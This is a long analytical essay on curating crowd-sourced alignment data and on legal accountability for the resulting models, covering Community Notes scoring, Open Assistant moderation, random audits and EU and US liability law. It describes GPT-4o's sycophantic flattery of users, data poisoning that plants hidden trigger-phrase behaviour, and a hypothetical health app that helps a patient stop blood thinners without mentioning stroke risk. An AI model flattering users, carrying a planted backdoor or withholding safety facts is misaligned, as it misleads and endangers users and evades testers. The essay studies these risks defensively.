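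OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Proving that every rater was a real person would not have helped, and neither would adding more raters who made the same quick judgement. It would have been better to ask a family a month later whether the advice had served them well, which they can't know when they rate it.

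### Checking who contributes

A curator can check the person before reading anything they have sent. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. To get this evidence, a website can ask for a phone number, a government document or a scan of the face or eye. Ideally, the website confirms that the person is unique without learning who they are.

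Weak versions of this check are cheap to defeat. X requires a verified phone number from people who rate its Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such an account costs about $3 a month to maintain. If a story collection had the same rule and accepted only one story per account, someone could submit 250 bad stories for about $750. That would stop a prankster but not a company or a government. Chatbot Arena's defences include logins, puzzles to screen out bots and limits on how fast people can vote. These make an attack even more expensive but don't rule it out.

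Stricter checks keep out honest people too. Some have no suitable documents, and others have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone whose government punishes criticism may have much to say about how a model should discuss it, but can safely say so only if nobody can trace the words to them. The same goes for a member of a strict religious community who disagrees with its elders. The former prisoners who wrote a rule about parole officers would also have taken a risk by signing it.

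Anonymity also lets a saboteur return under a new name after a ban. A reasonable compromise is for a separate body to check identities and give each person one lasting pseudonym. The curator would see the pseudonym's history but not the name behind it. A hacker or a court order could still expose the identity records, though, and for some dissidents that risk would be too great.

The amount of anonymity a curator can allow depends on what people are contributing. A reviewer can judge a story without knowing who wrote it, but a vote has no content to inspect and should count only if it comes from a person who hasn't already voted. A project could therefore accept anonymous stories, with extra review, but require proof of personhood from anyone who rates them.

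### Filters and fellow volunteers

Software can easily remove duplicates, spam and text that contains private details or abuse. People have to read the rest, and a large project will rarely have enough staff to do so. Open Assistant, which the German non-profit LAION started in 2022, asked its volunteers to check one another's work. They wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an AI assistant, then rated and ranked the results. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

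Several volunteers reviewed each opening request before anyone could reply to it. If enough people marked a message as spam, the software removed it. Messages marked as hateful, sexual or revealing private details went to human moderators, who could delete a single message or everything its author had written. Volunteers earned points when others ranked their replies highly and lost points for spam. A "Trollboard" listed the people with the most complaints, so that moderators knew whom to check first.

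Software alone was not enough. In a sample of 74,781 messages, reviewers and moderators had deleted 3,422, or 4.6%. A standard program for detecting abuse gave the deleted messages an average obscenity score of 2.0%, compared with 0.6% for the rest, but it would still have rated most of the deleted messages harmless. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that some were inaccurate or badly written, and others had to be removed because they replied to a deleted message.

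Peer review is limited by who the reviewers are. Among the volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% were men and the median age was 26. A few very active people supplied a large share of the material. Such a group can recognise spam as well as anyone, but few of its members will have had to decide what to tell a dying parent, and they may not notice when an answer is subtly unkind.

Volunteers also prefer some jobs to others. Writing opening requests was so popular that the project held a lottery to decide which ones to continue, and 52,159 of its 66,497 conversations contained only a request. A story project could face the same imbalance, with many more people willing to write than to review.

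A language model could do the reviewing instead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this shifts decisions from contributors to the AI judge and whoever writes its instructions. If the instructions are to reject "unhelpful" stories, their author has to decide whether a story in which the assistant keeps a family's secret is helpful.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

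Community Notes deals with one-sided reviewers by looking for agreement among people who usually disagree. Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, set out the formula that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ stand for the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Each is positive on one side of a dividing line and negative on the other, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls these sides camps. If the rater and note are in the same camp, the product of *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that shared viewpoints can't explain. Software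 estimates all these values from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. X can display a note only if *i*ₙ is above about 0.40.

Suppose 100 people rate two stories about the dying mother. Ninety belong to one camp, with *f*ᵤ = 0.5, and ten to the other, with *f*ᵤ = −0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that μ + *i*ᵤ = 0.3 for everyone, and leave out a correction that pulls the estimates towards zero.

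| Story | Helpful, camp of 90 | Helpful, camp of 10 | Helpful, overall | Viewpoint *f*ₙ | Score *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant urges the family to tell her now | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The assistant suggests asking what she wants to know | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

The first story is slightly more popular overall, but it fails because its support comes almost entirely from one camp. Its score is 0.2, which is the midpoint between the camps' average ratings (0.5) minus the baseline that everyone gives (0.3). The size of the larger camp doesn't affect the score.

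This works well for correcting falsehoods. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by a majority of at least 84%.

However, the method rejects a lot of good material. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published software on simulated ratings. When every rater rated every note, only 1.3% of the truly helpful notes failed. When notes received as few ratings as they do on X, more than 40% failed, even with honest raters. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, no helpful notes passed.

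People can also fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, calculated that a group controlling accounts that appear to disagree could push some poor notes over the threshold. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores would need fewer than ten extra ratings, at a cost of about $30 for one note. This estimate covers only the central formula, and X has other safeguards. X has since added a check in which it asks certain contributors to rate a note, and blocks the note if their score differs too much from its main score. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. A curator of alignment data should use the same check, because reviewers who can't choose what they review are much harder to organise.

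The formula would be a good way to choose rules for a common minimum, which need support from people who otherwise disagree, but a bad way to choose all the stories. Like the vote on the public constitution, it leaves out whatever the camps disagree about. It would therefore exclude the first story in the table, even though that story is neither a mistake nor an act of sabotage.

X also places everyone on a single scale that mostly reflects politics. Attitudes to dying may depend more on religion or medical tradition. If both political camps consisted mainly of people from one religion, that religion's view could be mistaken for common ground.

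The number of submissions and ratings needed is also a practical problem. Only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes that Selvam and colleagues examined had reached helpful status. At that rate, a project that wanted 12,000 stories would need about 150,000 submissions. If each submission got ten ratings, the project would need 1.5 million ratings, more than three times as many as Open Assistant collected.

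A curator could sort stories using the formula's viewpoint number as well as its score. Stories with high scores would go into the shared training data. Popular stories with a strong viewpoint would go to communities that wanted them for their own adapters, and only stories that neither camp valued would be left out.

### Random audits

Reviewers will miss things, so a curator should also pick some accepted contributions at random and have experts read them closely. Suppose 250 of a million stories are bad and the experts read a random 1% of the million. Each bad story has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 250 are left out is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. The audit therefore has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. The table shows other audit sizes, assuming that a 2,000-word story takes eight minutes to read.

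| Share read | Chance of finding at least one bad story | Bad stories removed on average | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 0.25 | 130 hours |
| 1% | 92% | 2.5 | 1,300 hours |
| 10% | almost 100% | 25 | 13,000 hours |
| 60% | almost 100% | 150 | 80,000 hours |

The 1% audit is good at revealing that there are bad stories, but it leaves about 247 of the 250 in place. To cut the number to 100, which was too few to plant a habit in the pretraining experiments, the experts would have to read 600,000 stories, about 40 years' work for one person. Even then, 100 might be enough for some other kind of poisoning.

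If a single account submitted all 250 stories, a curator who finds one can find the rest by checking that account's other submissions. This doesn't work if the stories came from 250 accounts with nothing visibly in common, which is another reason to make accounts hard to create. A curator can also read a larger share of the stories from newcomers and from people whose stories closely resemble one another.

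The 92% figure holds only if the experts recognise every bad story they read. If they notice only half of the bad stories, the chance of finding at least one falls to 71%. An audit also won't catch feedback like the thumbs-up clicks, because no single click is wrong.

### A trial training run

Some problems with contributions appear only after a model is trained on them. Before using a collection, a developer can train one copy of a model with it and another without it, then compare their behaviour. This check is the most likely to catch sincere contributions that have a bad combined effect, but only if the tests measure the relevant behaviour.

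OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o before releasing it. The model did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial had partly repeated the mistake made in training, because both relied on what users liked in the moment.

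OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's personality block a release, even when its metrics are good. A curator of public contributions could also invite several communities to write tests before seeing the results. The curator should test all the contributions together as well.

Poisoning is harder to catch this way. The fine-tuned models that Souly and colleagues poisoned did about as well on standard tests as clean ones and behaved normally unless the hidden phrase appeared. A tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to type it by chance.

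### Keeping records and removing mistakes

A public record of sources helps people trace a problem that the earlier checks missed. For each contribution, it could list the author's pseudonym, any organisation that paid for the work, whether a language model helped write it and which checks it passed. Outsiders could then see, for example, that one charity had sponsored a third of the stories about animals. But Allen and colleagues point out that even cryptographic tools, which can prove which source a piece of data came from, can't prove that the data is correct.

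Openness also helps attackers. X publishes its Community Notes software and ratings, which allowed researchers to find the weaknesses described above and would allow a manipulator to plan attacks that exploit them. X releases the ratings 48 hours late so that nobody can respond to them immediately. A curator could also delay publication, and could keep the details of some filters private while publishing the reasons for rejecting contributions. The curator would need to warn contributors that even a pseudonymous story may contain enough detail to identify a family.

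Deleting a story from the collection does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before it trained on the story, then repeat the later training stages without the story. This is easier if contributions enter in midtraining, because the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. Removing contributions is easier still if they are in an adapter, which an operator can switch off. Further training on clean data is less certain to work, because it weakened the planted habit slowly.

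OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in about 24 hours because it ran the model on its own computers and had kept an earlier version. Nobody can withdraw the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it needs stricter checks before release.

### The curator's power

Anyone who can reject bad contributions can also reject unwelcome values. Open Assistant's guidelines asked for replies that were polite, concise, friendly and alert to safety, and volunteers marked messages that broke the guidelines. These requests are sensible, but someone who thinks a model should be blunt would have found it hard to get that view into the data.

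The early version of Community Notes shows how a quality check can turn into a test of conformity. It ignored raters whose judgements matched the system's provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar rule for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of the raters. People who often disagree with the verdict may be poor judges of whether a correction is accurate and clear. But if the question is what to tell a dying woman, they may disagree because their community has a different custom, and the rule would exclude them for it.

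Letting contributors overrule the curator would not solve this. In the GPT-4o case, the users who tried the model liked it, but the few experts who had doubts were right. Someone needs the authority to reject popular material, and outsiders need a way to see how that person uses this authority.

The curator could publish its rules for rejecting contributions before collecting any, then publish what it rejected and why. Open Assistant released the messages it had filtered out as spam in a separate file, so anyone can check those decisions. Rejected text that contains private details or dangerous instructions can't go online, but independent reviewers could read it in confidence.

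Random audits also work well for checking the curator. If 1% of rejections were unfair, reviewers who read 300 rejections chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one unfair one. Reading that many would take about 40 hours, which a small panel could manage every month. Contributing communities should choose the panel, because reviewers the curator picked might share its idea of what is unfair.

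## Who is accountable when a model's values have many authors?

A panel can tell a curator that rejecting a story was unfair, but it can't compensate someone the finished model has hurt. "Accountable" can mean three things here. A company is liable if a court can make it pay for harm. It is answerable if it has to explain what it did and why. It is removable if the people affected can take away its power, as voters can with a government. A company can be any one of these without being the others.

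### One injury and four parties

Suppose 5,000 people, all using pseudonyms, write 12,000 stories about AI assistants that give medical advice. Many of the writers have had doctors who lectured them, so the assistants in their stories respect a patient's decisions without arguing. A non-profit curator selects the stories and gives them to a developer for free. The developer uses them in midtraining, then sells access to the model to a company that runs a health app.

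A man who takes blood thinners tells the app that he is tired of the bruises and wants to stop. It replies that the choice is his and helps him plan how to stop, without mentioning that his risk of a stroke will rise. He stops taking the pills and has a stroke.

| Party | Can the man identify it? | What did it control? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Only if somebody kept identity records | Two or three stories each | Rarely |
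| Curator | Yes, if the developer names it | Which stories entered the collection | Only if insured |
| Developer | Yes, once he knows whose model the app uses | Training, testing and release | Probably |
| App company | Yes | Choice of model, instructions to it, checks on its answers | Depends on its size |

The values came from the contributors, but the two companies had most of the control and have most of the money.

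### What the companies have to explain

In the European Union, the AI Act requires a model's developer to explain itself in several ways. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. They apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The curator and the contributors are not providers, so these duties don't apply to them.

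How much the developer has to explain depends on who wants to know. The EU's AI Office can request technical documentation, including details of the training data. The app company must receive information about where the data came from and how it was selected. The public gets a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires this summary to cover at least public and private datasets, text collected from websites, users' data and synthetic data. The man might learn from it that the developer used the stories, but probably not who wrote them or whether anyone had noticed how rarely the assistants mentioned risks.

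He could learn even less if the model were free and open-source. Its provider might not have to write the documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, though it must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy. To qualify for this exemption, the provider must publish the model's parameters and let people use, change and share the model without charging for it. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act treats as a systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one.

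American law could also require more openness. McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech would prevent the government from dictating much of what an AI constitution contains. (Frazier also proposed the People's AI Constitution Council.) They think Congress could probably force companies to publish their constitutions, because courts allow mandatory disclosure of uncontroversial facts. Requiring a company to list the public proposals it had rejected would seem to fit that category, but requiring it to justify each rejection might not, since the company would have to express opinions.

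Rules about medical advice are easier to regulate than most other rules in a model's constitution. McMullan and Frazier compare them to product instructions, whereas a rule about whether a model may tell white lies expresses a company's values. A law requiring health apps to warn people about stopping a prescribed medicine would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than a law on how honest a company's model should be.

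### Who has to pay in Europe

To get compensation, the man would rely on the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*). It makes manufacturers liable, even if they were not careless, for injuries caused by defective products, including software. It covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026.

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. So suppose the man lives in Hungary and the app goes on sale in January 2027.

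The companies might first argue that advice is information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* predicts that AI companies will cite the Krone case, in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice printed in a newspaper. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains why this defence may fail. It gives the example of a website showing a home remedy that mistakenly says eight hours instead of eight minutes. If the website merely displays a remedy that someone posted, the mistake is information. If an AI system writes the remedy, the system's own functioning has caused the injury, and its manufacturer can be liable. The app composed its reply to the man, so it resembles the second case.

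The companies might also argue that they provide a service, which the Directive doesn't cover unless the service is part of a product. The European Law Institute suggests identifying the software's user by looking at who chose it, who decides when to run it, who types the request and who checks the answer. Here the user is the man, just as someone who checks a mole with a skin-cancer app is the user of that app. If a hospital had used the same model to advise him, the hospital would be the user and its advice would be a service, though the developer could still be liable for the software. These are the Institute's proposals, and the Court of Justice has yet to decide how to distinguish products from services in such cases.

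If the app is a defective product, the app company is liable as its manufacturer. The developer is probably liable too, because the model is a component of the app. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. Under the European Union's rules, neither company's liability to the injured person is reduced because contributors helped cause the harm, and no contract can limit it.

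The contributors are probably safe, since a story is information. The curator is less clearly safe, because a component can be any "intangible" item built into a product, and a lawyer might argue that a collection of stories is one. The best reply is an analogy with open-source software. According to the preamble to the same law, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), people who contribute to such software outside a business are not putting it on the market. If a manufacturer builds it into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects and the volunteers are not. Stories aren't software, but it would be odd to treat people who write them more harshly than people who write code. The curator would lose much of this protection if it sold the collection.

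### What the man would have to prove

The man must show that the app was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court would probably ask whether the public is entitled to expect a health app to mention the risk of a stroke before helping someone stop a blood thinner.

The developer might argue in its defence that the 5,000 contributors were members of the public who wanted an assistant that doesn't argue with patients, so the model met the public's expectations. This is a weak argument, because people who volunteer to write about bad experiences with doctors don't represent the whole public. Most of them might also have wanted the assistant to mention the stroke risk once and then respect the man's decision. Their stories show what they valued, but nobody asked them how much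 danger they would accept.

He wouldn't have to find the stories that taught the model to behave this way. If he presents a plausible case, the court can order the companies to hand over relevant evidence, and it will presume the app was defective if they refuse. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of his injury. The companies can challenge these presumptions. According to the preamble to the European Union's law, he wouldn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult.

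Proving causation could still be hard, because the man made the final decision. The European Law Institute notes that this is especially difficult when software only prompts a person to act. A court could also reduce his compensation if it found him partly at fault, for example for ignoring his doctor's warnings.

Suppose somebody sabotaged the model by planting stories that made it give dangerous advice only when a rare phrase appeared. The developer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states can opt out of this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. A Finnish victim could therefore win a case that a German victim would lose.

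Many harms from badly chosen values fall outside the Directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. If a model gave worse career advice to women, or pressed a family to tell their dying mother the truth and caused them distress but no medically recognised harm, the people harmed would have no claim under the Directive. They might have one under national law, but the European Law Institute points out that the EU has no common rules on negligence. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some negligence claims easier to prove.

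Britain may follow the EU in imposing strict liability for software and AI systems. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed this. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

### When a community tunes the model itself

The answers change if a patients' association downloads an open-weight model and tunes it on the stories. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, the association would become the provider only if the tuning used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Tuning it on 30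 million tokens of stories would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, and the limit is roughly 170,000 times higher. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also lists a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ calculations, which is still more than 2,600 times what the association would use.

Tuning a model can change its values or damage its safeguards with very little computation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would almost never apply to the communities that tune models this way. When the duties do apply, the European Commission asks the modifier to document only its changes and the new training data.

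The Product Liability Directive has a test better suited to tuning. Unless product-safety rules set another standard, a modification is substantial if it changes what the product does in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen and creates or increases a danger. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part of the product their modification didn't affect. This may be hard to prove for a language model, because tuning it on one subject can change its behaviour on others.

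The association would probably be exempt if it shared its version free of charge and outside any business, but a hospital that tuned the model for its own patients might not be. In Veedfald, an earlier case discussed by the European Law Institute, a Danish patient could bring a product liability claim over a defective fluid that the hospital service had made for its own use. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to software closely tied to medical care. If it does, a hospital that chooses its model's values would also take on a manufacturer's liability.

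### American cases on AI developers

In the United States, product liability law differs from state to state. The ruling closest to the man's case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the boy's mother treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also let her continue a claim against Google, which had allegedly supplied the underlying model and helped integrate it. That part of the ruling resembles how the EU treats component makers, and suggests that our developer couldn't simply refer the man to the app company. But the judge decided only whether the claims could go forward, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

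In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. In a social media case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for how they designed their platforms and for failing to warn users. The European Law Institute, which describes both cases, notes that the highest courts have decided few such claims and that many were settled.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. A developer might argue in its defence that a model's harmful attitude came from the contributors who wrote the stories. Courts disagree about whether a platform keeps this protection when its software selects and ranks other people's posts. The argument looks weaker for a developer whose model wrote a new answer that no contributor had submitted.

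### When the curator is a DAO

Suppose the curator were a DAO, whose members chose the stories by voting with crypto tokens. If it had no legal form, an American court might treat it as a general partnership, which can arise without any paperwork when people run a business together for profit. Each partner can be personally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so someone who bought $50 of tokens could in theory owe the man far more than that.

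The cases so far come from finance. In June 2023 a federal court in California ordered Ooki DAO, which ran a trading system, to pay a financial regulator a $643,542 penalty. The court accepted that a DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, but nobody appeared in its defence, and the order didn't make individual members pay. In a related private case that March, another California judge found it plausible that holders of the DAO's crypto token were partners, and let customers who had lost money in a theft continue suing.

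The Lido DAO ruling of November 2024 shows that the members most at risk are those who help run a DAO. Lido helps people earn rewards on Ethereum, and a man who had lost money on its crypto token sued the DAO and four investment firms. A federal judge in California found it plausible that Lido was a general partnership and that three of the firms were partners, because the complaint described their involvement in running it. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth firm because the complaint didn't show that it had played a meaningful part. All these rulings on partnership came at an early stage, when judges assume that the facts alleged are true.

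Unpaid volunteers collecting stories would be hard to describe as a for-profit business. The risk of liability would rise if the DAO sold its collection to developers and its members expected their crypto tokens to gain value. Members who read proposals and vote would also face more risk than those who ignored everything, which would discourage the participation the DAO needs.

Forming a legal entity largely solves this problem. Since 2021 Wyoming has let a DAO register as a limited liability company. A second law, in force since July 2024, lets a DAO with at least 100 members and a non-profit purpose become a legal entity. Membership alone then doesn't make someone liable for the DAO's debts. A curator with 5,000 contributors could easily use this form. The man could then sue one organisation, but it might have no money, so any developer that uses the collection should check that the curator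 has insurance.

### How should the blame be divided?

European product law comes close to holding developers responsible for whatever they train on. A developer can test the finished model, reject a collection of stories and spread the cost of claims across millions of customers. Holding it responsible also stops it from blaming the many contributors. But a company that pays for every bad outcome will want to make every decision. It may accept only the blandest stories, or none, and then use its liability as a reason to keep control of the model's values.

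Developer liability is a serious problem for decentralised alignment, though perhaps a smaller one than it first appears. The developer is just as liable for text written by its own staff or by another model, so liability discourages public contributions only if they are riskier or more expensive to check. Checking them probably does cost more, but a public fund could pay for some of that work, which would be better than exempting developers from liability when a contribution causes harm.

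Others would make the curator share the duty. It was the only party that read all 12,000 stories before training, so it had the best chance to notice that the assistants almost never mentioned a risk. But if it has €200,000 in the bank and the man's losses come to €600,000, a successful claim would bankrupt it without fully compensating him. Only large organisations could then afford to be curators. A developer might even fund a weak non-profit as curator to share the blame.

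A narrower duty would work better, under which the curator could be responsible only for following its published procedure and telling the developer about any problems it found. EU law offers a way to protect the curator from other claims. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software component can agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from that company if the component is defective. The injured person can still claim in full from the manufacturer. Developers could make the same promise to curators.

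The case for sparing contributors is mainly practical. If all 5,000 shared the €600,000 equally, each would owe €120, less than it would cost to sue them. If each were liable for the whole amount, the man's lawyers would go after the few who had used their real names and owned a house. Volunteers would then hide their identities or stop writing. A 1997 US federal law already protects unpaid volunteers for non-profits from liability for ordinary carelessness, but not for gross negligence or deliberate harm. It doesn't protect the non-profit itself.

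Contributors would remain liable for bad faith, such as planting poisoned stories or hiding that a drug company had paid for them. But people who act in bad faith are the least likely to leave a name. The rule would also not cover sincere campaigners, who can do more damage than a saboteur. A group that believed blood thinners were a fraud might submit 300 stories to save people from them. Suing the group would be unnecessary, because the curator could reject the stories and the developer would still be liable if it used them.

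A company can still use public input as an excuse outside court. After an accident, it might tell journalists that 5,000 ordinary people shaped its model, as critics of participation-washing would expect. A company that advertises the public's role should therefore state, in the same place, which decisions it kept for itself.

### Records, appeals and audits

Five tools could make it easier to hold these parties to account. None of them depends on a blockchain.

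| Tool | What it could do for the man | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned constitution | Show which rule on medical advice applied that day | Show that the model followed the rule |
| Signed contribution records | Show whether one group supplied many of the stories | Show why the curator accepted them |
| Published reasons | Show whether anyone knew of the risk and dismissed it | Change the decision |
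| Appeals body | Get the advice changed without a lawsuit | Bind a company that hasn't agreed to comply |
| Outside audit | Show whether other users get the same advice | Compensate anyone |

Laukkonen and colleagues compare versioned constitutions to the numbered documents that set the internet's technical standards, some of which come with a comment period and a record of each change. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay by a former head of growth at Arbitrum's DAO, complains that Anthropic could change Claude's constitution tomorrow, whereas Arbitrum's members have to follow a public procedure. But only about a tenth of those eligible took part in Arbitrum's votes, which the author blames on people correctly expecting to be ignored. A good amendment record makes a company answerable for its changes, but it doesn't let outsiders stop them.

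Signed records would let each contributor digitally sign a story under a lasting pseudonym. If the man's lawyers found that 300 of the stories came from one campaign, they could ask whether the curator had known. The signatures would also protect honest contributors, because nobody could later attribute a poisoned story to them. The curator would have to keep the records for a long time because, according to Legal 500, EU claims can generally begin up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

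Published reasons are easier to provide and probably more useful. OpenAI, for example, explained that it had rejected proposals to allow erotica and tailored political content because of the risks. In our case, suppose a reviewer had warned that the stories never mentioned the dangers of stopping treatment, and the curator had replied that warnings would spoil them. This exchange would help the man more than 12,000 signatures would. But a court could use such a frank reply against the curator, which gives the curator a reason to write less down. A rule that held missing records against curators, but never honest mistakes in those records, would reduce this problem.

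An appeals body would help people whose harm is too small for a lawsuit or falls outside the law. McMullan and Frazier point out that no independent body currently settles disputes about what an AI constitution means. Such a body could hear complaints from contributors whose stories a curator rejected and from people like the man, who contributed nothing. It would need access to internal records, and the developer would have to promise by contract to follow its rulings or retrain the model within a fixed time. Because the developer would agree voluntarily, this arrangement should raise fewer free-speech problems in the United States than a law imposing the same rulings.

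Of these tools, only audits test the model directly. An auditor could put the man's question to the app in 500 wordings and count how often it mentioned a stroke. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that governments could set broad goals and license private auditors to check whether companies meet them. They want auditors to check whether a model upholds the values its community chose, as well as whether it produces harmful text. For the health app, auditors would check that it respects patients' decisions and gives them the facts they need to decide. The auditor should not depend on the developer for its next contract.

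If a developer could do only two of these, the best choice would be to publish reasons and have outsiders audit the model. Together, the reasons and audits would show what people knew before the accident and what the model does now.

### Who can be dismissed?

The essay by Arbitrum's former employee argues that "accountability without consequence is theatre". Compensation is one consequence, but it leaves the same people in charge. After paying the man, the developer could keep using the same curator, who could keep choosing stories in the same way.

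The curator is the easiest party to make removable. It could be a membership association whose contributors elect the board and can vote it out. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly propose that professions or local communities form cooperatives to collect their own values, and that members who disagree be able to leave with a copy of the material. But the contributors were not the people harmed, so the board should also include patients who use the app and people its advice affects indirectly, like the dying mother.

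Users can't vote out a developer's management. They can stop using the app, and the app company can switch to another model, but neither would have known to do so before the stroke. A developer could go a little further by agreeing to stop using a collection in future models if the curator's elected board withdrew it. The developer would still own the model and decide what replaced the stories, but the people affected would have a power that courts don't give them.
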